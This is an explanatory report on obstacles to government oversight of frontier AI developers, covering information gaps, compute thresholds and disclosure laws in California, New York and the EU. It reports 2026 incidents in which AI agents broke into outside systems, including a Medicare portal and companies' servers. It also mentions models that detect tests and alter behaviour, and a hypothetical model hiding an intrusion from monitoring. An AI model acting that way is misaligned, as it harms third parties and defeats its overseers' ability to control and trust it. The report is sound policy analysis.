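# Barriers to government oversight of frontier AI developers: information gaps, liability and evaluation limits

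## What is government oversight of frontier AI developers, and what stands in its way?

Government oversight of frontier AI developers means public authorities finding out what the companies building the most capable AI models are doing, judging how dangerous it is, and holding those companies to account. This oversight is new. In October 2023, a US executive order set reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and the first international AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England a few days later. The next US administration rescinded the order. The European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models under its AI Act until August 2026.

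### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising a contract. There is no agreed definition more exact than this. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on relative capability, risk and computing power, along with the view that the term is hype. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of standard tests. Under either of the last two definitions, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as others surpass it.

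Deployment means putting a model to use, usually by releasing it. A developer can release a model to the public through an app, offer it to selected customers, or publish its weights, the trained numbers that encode what it has learned. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as programming or research, whether or not the model ever reaches a customer. Oversight that begins at release can miss much of this internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they offer the public.

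A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer might promise to restrict access to a model once tests suggest that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The documents differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set for dangerous capabilities, and what happens when a model crosses one.

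### Four tasks and what blocks them

A government has to learn what a developer is building. Information asymmetry blocks this, because the developer knows facts that the government needs and cannot find out alone. Only the developer knows for certain what data it used, which safety problems arose in training and how the model scored on internal tests.

A government also has to judge how dangerous a model is, and even full access to the model would not be enough for that. Pre-release test scores do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Computer scientists cannot yet show that a frontier model meets a numerical standard of reliability, as engineers often can for systems in older safety-critical industries.

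Even when the danger is clear, the government must still make the developer act, for example by adding a safeguard or holding back a release. Commercial competition discourages such steps, because a company that delays for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A regulator without the legal power to require them depends on the company's agreement.

The last task is to assign responsibility when a model causes harm, which falls largely to courts and liability law. Courts have little experience of such cases. A claimant may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the blame may be shared among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. Lack of information is a problem here too, because the developer holds much of the evidence of whether it took care.

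Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties by their source instead of by the task they obstruct. They describe ten challenges in four categories:

- **Gaps in scientific understanding.** Training objectives capture only part of what developers want, researchers cannot reliably explain a model's outputs, and tests before release are a poor guide to the real world.
- **Information asymmetries.** Developers disclose little about training data, and outsiders lack the money and access to repeat or check their work.
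- **Market failures.** Competition rewards speed over safety, and it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.
- **Institutional design and coordination.** AI moves faster than legislation, many sectors rely on the same few models, and harm can cross borders.

Liability is included among the market failures because it affects a developer's incentive to spend on safety. The developer pays for a safety measure, but much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Liability is the ordinary legal means of making whoever caused the harm pay for it, so doubt about whether a court would do so weakens the developer's incentive. Competition weakens it further.

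Institutional barriers do not correspond to any one of the four tasks because they slow all of them. Staffing is one example. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the EU's model evaluation unit days before the Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models.

### The evidence dilemma

Models change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, so a government has to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting while the risk may be growing. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

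One argument for waiting to regulate is that if legislators write rules before anyone understands the problem, the rules may do nothing or do damage, and they tend to stay in place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add that strict rules can drive development to countries with less oversight. They also find that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible catastrophe before the science is certain, gives little guidance about what to regulate. Developers also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, which would wreck their reputations and lead to harsher rules.

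The main argument for acting early is that major legislation takes years while the best models improve from month to month, so a government that waits until the harm is obvious will finish late. Some decisions also cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an opinion piece published by Just Security in spring 2026, argues for early action using the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic. According to the company, the model could find and exploit security flaws that software makers had not yet discovered. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that run critical infrastructure. No regulator had required this restriction, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The episode is good evidence that the decision was Anthropic's alone, but weaker evidence that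 a regulator would have decided better, since the article describes Anthropic's choice as reasonable.

Waiting may not produce more evidence where developers hold most of the data. A government with no right to ask for it could wait for years and learn little beyond what the companies chose to publish. This is a reason to act early on information, even for people who doubt the case for heavier rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence. Winter and Bullock would have governments build expertise, reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and the capacity to test models now, and avoid overregulating in the meantime. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for a reporting form, but less so for compulsory testing before release, which they also have in mind and which could hold up a launch.

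### Whom the laws cover

Any law on frontier developers must define who counts as one. "Among the most capable" is an awkward legal test because nobody knows how a model will perform until it exists. Legislators instead set a threshold for a measurable quantity and place heavier duties on developers who exceed it.

The most common measure for setting thresholds is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more counts by default as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that a lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The 2023 US executive order used 10^26 FLOP, as do several US laws and bills. Thresholds can also be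 financial. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Revenue tests spare small companies from duties they lack the staff to carry out.

Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply, and data centre operators may be able to check it from outside. It also places the burden on few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Company size is a cruder guide. Bommasani and colleagues warn that generic size tests can miss small firms with highly influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and can cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

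A fixed compute threshold can cover both too many models and too few. As training runs grow, it covers models that are no longer at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and tenfold is the difference between the EU and American thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has long since been overtaken by newer models, but an Austrian regulator estimates that its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

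The threshold also misses models that ought to count. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Developers also rely more than they used to on reinforcement learning, which is further training by trial and reward after the first round (pre-training), and on inference compute, which is extra computing power used when the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it names four ways to reach frontier ability while staying under the threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or spend heavily on inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments depend on developers' own reports of their compute and have no independent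 technical means of checking them.

For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues and *Beyond Training* would keep compute only as an easy first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. EU law leaves room for this, since regulators may also consider test results or the number of users, and a scientific panel can issue an alert about a model below the compute threshold. Winter and Bullock want definitions that officials can update without waiting for a new statute. With this flexibility, however, a company may learn only after building a model, or even after releasing it, that the stricter duties apply.

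### Who oversees what

As of early December 2026, the EU has the broadest binding regime of the five compared here. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed it and Meta had not.

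The US federal government has relied mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models for national security risks. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to submit advanced models for review. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration used export controls that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to advanced models. Export controls are binding, but Congress did not design them for AI safety. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would impose mandatory duties, is pending. The binding US rules on frontier safety come from the states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California,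 New York, Illinois and Connecticut.

The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release with the developers' cooperation. Since 2023, China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers AI risk more broadly but is guidance.

| Jurisdiction | Main overseer | Binding | Voluntary |
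|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office of the European Commission | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Code of Practice |
| UK | AI Security Institute | No statute specific to frontier models | Testing before release |
| US federal government | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for testing | No frontier safety statute; general powers such as export controls | Testing agreements; review under the June 2026 order |
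| US states | State authorities | California's law, in force since January 2026; New York's, from January 2027; laws in Illinois and Connecticut | Little of note |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for public generative AI services | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |

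## What do developers know that governments do not?

Some of what governments don't know about frontier models is in documents that a company could hand over. Other facts can be learned only by working with the model, which takes hardware and software that few outsiders have. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven sources of this imbalance, including access to the model, data, computing power and engineering tools.

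Outsiders cannot build their own copy to study either. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and find that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### Five kinds of hidden information

Details of the training data, such as its sources and how the company processed it, would help a regulator judge which dangerous skills a model is likely to have. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so a record of what a developer removed is evidence of which skills the finished model may have. Training data records could also expose the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

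A regulator could use a company's internal test results to check whether the company followed its own safety framework. Only the full set shows whether and when a model crossed one of the framework's thresholds, because published results can leave out failed runs, dropped tests and scores from earlier versions.

Incidents are cases in which a model caused harm or came close. A regulator that hears of one quickly can warn the victim and ask other developers to look for the same fault. Counting incidents over time also gives the regulator evidence about how models behave outside planned tests.

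Unreleased models are harder to learn about because customers never see them. Companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, since refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internal model may be allowed to do things that no customer's copy can, such as read the company's private code or start new training runs. A regulator that knew of these models could check how well the company guards them against theft and misuse. It would also have advance warning of abilities that may later reach the public.

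Developers also keep the reasoning behind their safety decisions to themselves, including who approved a release, which objections staff raised and what evidence the decision-makers had seen. A regulator with these facts could tell whether a company had weighed a risk and accepted it or had never noticed it.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share safety-critical information with governments and one another, and that independent experts receive enough of it to advise both. They expect policymakers to design more targeted rules as a result. Sharing with rivals is useful when several companies rely on the same supplier, as some discovered in 2026, although it sounds commercially unrealistic.

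### Why a regulator cannot simply ask

An agency normally first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction. It then compels the company to disclose information, assesses whether the company has complied with the law, and enforces the law if it has not. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence breaks down for models that a company uses only internally. Whether a law applies may depend on how much compute the company used in training, what the model can do and what staff use it for. The agency needs those facts to establish that the law applies, but it cannot demand them until it has done so.

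An agency can learn about a released model from people outside the company. Users complain, researchers run experiments, journalists investigate and competitors look for faults. A model used only inside the company normally gets none of this scrutiny, so the agency hears about it only from the company or a whistleblower.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from the developers it covers, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model in-house for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without the government finding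 out.

The problem is less severe for identifying the companies. Few firms can afford frontier training runs, and officials know most of their names. New York's law also helps by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state. But officials still do not know which models those firms are running internally or how capable those models are. Registration does not provide this information, and a power to demand documents is of little use when officials do not know the documents exist.

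Even a developer's full answer to a government goes out of date. Customers want stable versions of a product, but a company can retrain an internal model every day on its own code and keep connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and has substantially different abilities by March, after a series of changes that the company considered too small to report.

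Regulators in some other industries do not face this problem. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to declare any internal model above a set threshold without being asked. The rule would still be hard to enforce, because someone would have to discover any model that a company failed to declare.

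### How companies can shape the evidence

A government that cannot compel disclosure sees what companies choose to produce and release. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four types of practice that can keep risks hidden:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research takes place and how.
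- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the findings, inside the company as well as outside.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far other people trust evidence of a risk.
- **Acknowledgement:** avoiding or limiting recognition that the risk exists.

Cigarette makers ran the best-known campaign to cast doubt on evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts how tobacco executives met in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research rather than fight the scientific findings directly. Their companies then argued that the existing evidence was too weak to justify regulation.

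Research funding can affect which findings exist. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites studies that found strong correlations between industry funding and conclusions that favour the industry. The correlation does not prove that funding changed any results, since companies may fund researchers who already agree with them. In either case, a regulator reading the published research would get a skewed picture.

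Evidence that AI companies behave this way is thinner. AI Frontiers cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark to make its latest series look better. If so, Meta exaggerated what its product could do, which is different from hiding a danger. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives have abandoned the tobacco strategy and talk about existential risk instead of asking for more research. But a company can warn about future AI while keeping quiet about a fault in its current model.

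### Why silence does not expose a risky developer

Economic theory gives one reason to think governments might not need to compel disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies with good news will disclose it, so outsiders can infer that companies that stay silent have none.

Suppose a regulator oversees four developers whose models have expected harms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Each developer knows its own figure and wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible. The regulator knows the four figures but not which developer has which. Disclosure takes no money or effort, and nobody can lie. If a developer stays silent, the regulator assigns it the average figure for all silent developers.

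If all four stay silent, the regulator assigns each 2.5. The developers with 1 and 2 do better by disclosing. The two still silent then average 3.5, so the developer with 3 discloses too. Only the developer with 4 stays silent, and the regulator can work out its figure by elimination.

| Silent developers | Regulator's estimate for each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1 and 2 |
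| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

This result holds only if the regulator can check each disclosure. Otherwise, every developer, including the one with 4, can claim to have 1. The claims then carry no information, so the regulator's estimate for each developer returns to 2.5, and the safest developer gets no credit for its spending on safety. Outsiders can rarely repeat a frontier developer's internal tests, so they cannot check many of the industry's safety claims.

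Ronald Dye identified another weakness in 1985, which is that the regulator may not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each level of harm from 1 to 4, and only one in each pair has tested its model. The four untested developers stay silent because they have no figure to give. The tested developers at levels 1 and 2 disclose. If the tested developers at levels 3 and 4 stay silent, the average for the six silent developers is 17/6, or about 2.83. That estimate is lower than either one's true figure, so both stay silent, and the regulator cannot distinguish them from the developers that do not know their figures.

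In this example, a developer still does better by testing. It can disclose a result of 1 or 2 and otherwise accept an estimate of 2.83, so its average estimate across the four possible results is about 2.17. A developer that does not test gets 2.83 for certain. Developers have a reason not to test once hiding a bad result is difficult or dangerous. Suppose the law requires developers to report every test result but does not require them to test, and the regulator treats untested models as average, at 2.5. A developer that suspects its model is a 4 does better by not testing. The prospect of a lawsuit has a similar effect, because an internal report of a danger can become evidence that the company knew about it.

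Two of the policy options that Ezell and Bucknall list could reduce developers' incentive not to investigate their own models. If experiments were compulsory, developers could no longer use not having tested as an excuse. Broader legal privileges could keep candid internal findings out of court, but people harmed by a model would then lose some of the evidence they need.

Companies can also be unintentionally ignorant of their own practices. *Information About Data* (Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand) argues that privacy enforcement assumes, often wrongly, that firms know their own data practices. Information stays within one department, staff neglect to write it down, or people elsewhere in the company can't understand a report. Connecticut's S.B. 5 may help with the same problem in AI companies. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it requires large frontier developers to give their officers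 and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

In four incidents in 2026, AI models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during training or testing. These incidents make it possible to compare when developers knew something with when outsiders learned it.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Outsiders learned |
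|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; public on 23 September |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role in late July |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Late July | Public on 18 September; Google also told the affected companies and authorities, on dates it has not given |

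Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents (models that can take actions such as browsing and running code) were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered this on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates OpenAI's disclosure to late July. An attack can therefore alert outsiders to a model that the developer never released, if the victim notices the attack.

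According to OpenAI's account, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), an experimental, internal-only model found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved files. The company had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

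Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. A legal deadline that runs from when a developer learns of an incident could have shortened only the 29 days, because during the first 54 OpenAI had the evidence in its own logs but had not looked for it.

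The notice was also unreliable. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Officials who were still checking the agency's logs repeated this in an 18 September briefing for the responsible minister, which called the incident "low impact". OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. According to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), an OpenAI executive told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had waited too long and should have informed those affected at once, even without all the details.

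The Anthropic and Google breaches both occurred in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cybersecurity skills, as did breaches involving OpenAI and Meta models. In one Google test, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's system. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

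Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported it the next day. Google confirmed its breaches only after the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 18 September, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The two developers had similar news at about the same time, so the seven-week gap between their disclosures was largely a matter of choice.

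Google said it did not need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. That is relevant to how dangerous the model is, but a regulator would also want to know that one supplier's mistake had affected models from four developers. Under Grossman and Milgrom's conditions, Google's silence would have looked suspicious once its rivals had disclosed. In practice, someone who did not know which developers Irregular had tested could not tell whether a silent company had had a breach or had nothing to report.

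Known incidents also cannot show how many others remain undisclosed. Anthropic later reported a fourth breach. OpenAI found in a review that its models had been active on three other Australian government-related websites, although the material from at least one appears to have been public.

### When is secrecy justified?

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Training methods and data are trade secrets that rivals could copy. Details of a company's security would help a thief steal its models, including internal ones that may be more valuable targets than anything it sells. Some test findings are dangerous to publish, such as the exact instructions that get a model to help with a weapon.

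These arguments apply mainly to publication and have less force against confidential reporting to a government, which companies accepted in their 2024 Seoul commitments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes their promise to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors, including the companies' home governments. The promise applies only "as appropriate", which leaves each company a good deal of discretion.

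Companies also worry that a government will fail to keep their secrets. Hackers could steal a confidential report, or a transparency law could force officials to publish it. Kwon and Casper consider these concerns legitimate but point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets. Doing the same for AI would require secure facilities, expert staff and legal protection for what companies submit.

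The strength of the case for secrecy depends on what the government asks for. Copying a model's weights to a government server gives thieves another target, so a developer can reasonably prefer to have officials test the model on the developer's premises. Telling the government that a model exists, or that it has crossed a danger threshold, creates much less risk. A developer can report that a model helped with a weapon without including instructions for building it.

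The same distinction applies to security flaws. Keeping an unrepaired flaw from the public protects the system, but the system stays exposed if its owner isn't told either, as the Medicare portal did until September. Governments also have reasons to keep the public uninformed. Information Age reports that the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

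Courts are beginning to consider how far trade secrecy can limit public disclosure. The developer xAI asked a US court to suspend a state disclosure law while it challenges the law. According to Cooley, the court refused, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The court has not decided whether the law is valid, and xAI is appealing.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, although the court could not verify the tool's secret method. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that forced disclosure would largely solve that problem, because anyone with statistical training could then assess the tool. He expects disclosure to achieve less with frontier models, some of which can detect when they are being tested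 and change their behaviour. An overseer with full access to the weights and training logs could still misjudge such a model.

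## Do disclosure laws give governments the information they lack?

After the US government rescinded its 2023 reporting rules, American developers could again decide what to tell officials about a dangerous model. California removed part of that discretion with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to disclose information since August 2025.

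### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues outlined for California's governor. The developer decides how to manage the risks of its models and publishes its rules for doing so. The law then requires the developer to follow those rules, and the government checks whether the developer's claims are true.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this approach as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies design the safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, and the evidence they disclose helps legislators write better laws later.

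According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising little or by wording its promises vaguely.

Both state laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but they reserve most duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU puts its heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details.

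| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same | Signatories send it to the AI Office |
| Model report | Public, by the time of release; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Detailed report to the AI Office when the model goes on the market |
| Risk from internal use | Large developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set | Same, to the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule | Mainly the safety framework, in general terms |
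| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks | No protection in the Act | General EU whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

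The model report from a frontier developer below the revenue threshold contains almost nothing about danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, requires the report to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither duty applies to a model that the company only uses itself, because both begin when it makes the model available to someone else.

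California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a court finds that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

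These whistleblower rules do not protect an engineer who finds a hidden test result but has no safety duties, though California's general whistleblower law does if the result points to a violation. These rules also do not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a large frontier developer uses an unreleased model to write software. The model is above the compute threshold and runs partly in New York. On 1 March 2027 it gets past a network restriction, enters the servers of a European parts supplier and copies customer files. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost the supplier $2 million. The developer's staff discover the intrusion on 10 March.

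California requires a report only of a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

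Because the episode caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer's duty to report it to California depends on whether the model deceived the developer. If the model used a connection that nobody had blocked, the developer does not have to report the episode. If the model disguised its traffic to avoid the company's monitoring, staff have to judge whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase that SB 53 does not define. If they decide it does, the developer must report it by 25 March.

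The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first on a strict reading. If staff learned enough on 10 March, the report is due on 13 March, even if the investigation is unfinished. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company more room to argue that it had not yet discovered one.

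The EU Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the report would be due by 15 March. This duty doesn't depend on injury or deception. It is less clear whether EU rules cover an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used solely for scientific research. They also read the duty to report serious incidents as applying throughout a model's life. A developer could still argue that it never placed this model on the EU market.

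Small changes to the facts produce different results:

| What happened | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke in openly; nobody hurt | No report | No report | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| The model hid the break-in from its developer | 15 days, if catastrophic risk materially increased | 72 hours, on the same test | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| A thief copied the weights; nobody hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
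| Loss of control injured someone | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days if the harm is serious, 10 for a death |

Surprisingly, neither state law requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt, even if a foreign government took them. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but only to determine which employees the law protects.

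The break-ins of 2026 look much like the table's top row, since the developers involved reported no injuries. SB 53 was already in force, but unless a model had deceived its own developer, the company could have concluded in good faith that it did not have to report them to California. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to tell the victim, though other laws may, so faster reporting to a state would not by itself have helped Services Australia.

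Both states separately require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

### What the first year has shown

Little public information is available about compliance in California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the summary anonymous.

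A Stanford University group's study of 13 AI companies, which CalMatters (2025) reported on in December, provides a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. Only three of the companies regularly reported incidents, and the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the year. If SB 53 works, repeated studies of this kind should show an improvement, although they cannot cover confidential reports.

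The Carnegie report appeared in November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 became law. Ziosi and colleagues leave several basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Three of the writers, including the lead writer, Scott Singer, had also worked on the California report that proposed the law's approach. Their criticism of its weak points therefore deserves some weight, but their confidence in the overall design is less independent.

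New York has had more time to prepare. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes a registration portal that is already open and a new office within the Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office expects summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's office can also write binding rules and add reporting requirements, whereas California's agency lacks such broad power. New York's office could therefore close some of the statute's gaps without a new law.

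In spring 2026, EU officials relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting as far as discussing access. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect that August, and it sent its first binding requests for information the same month.

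Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, sent to developers, covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to safety and security measures, so it is unclear how many firms had to answer safety questions. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to attacks by their models.

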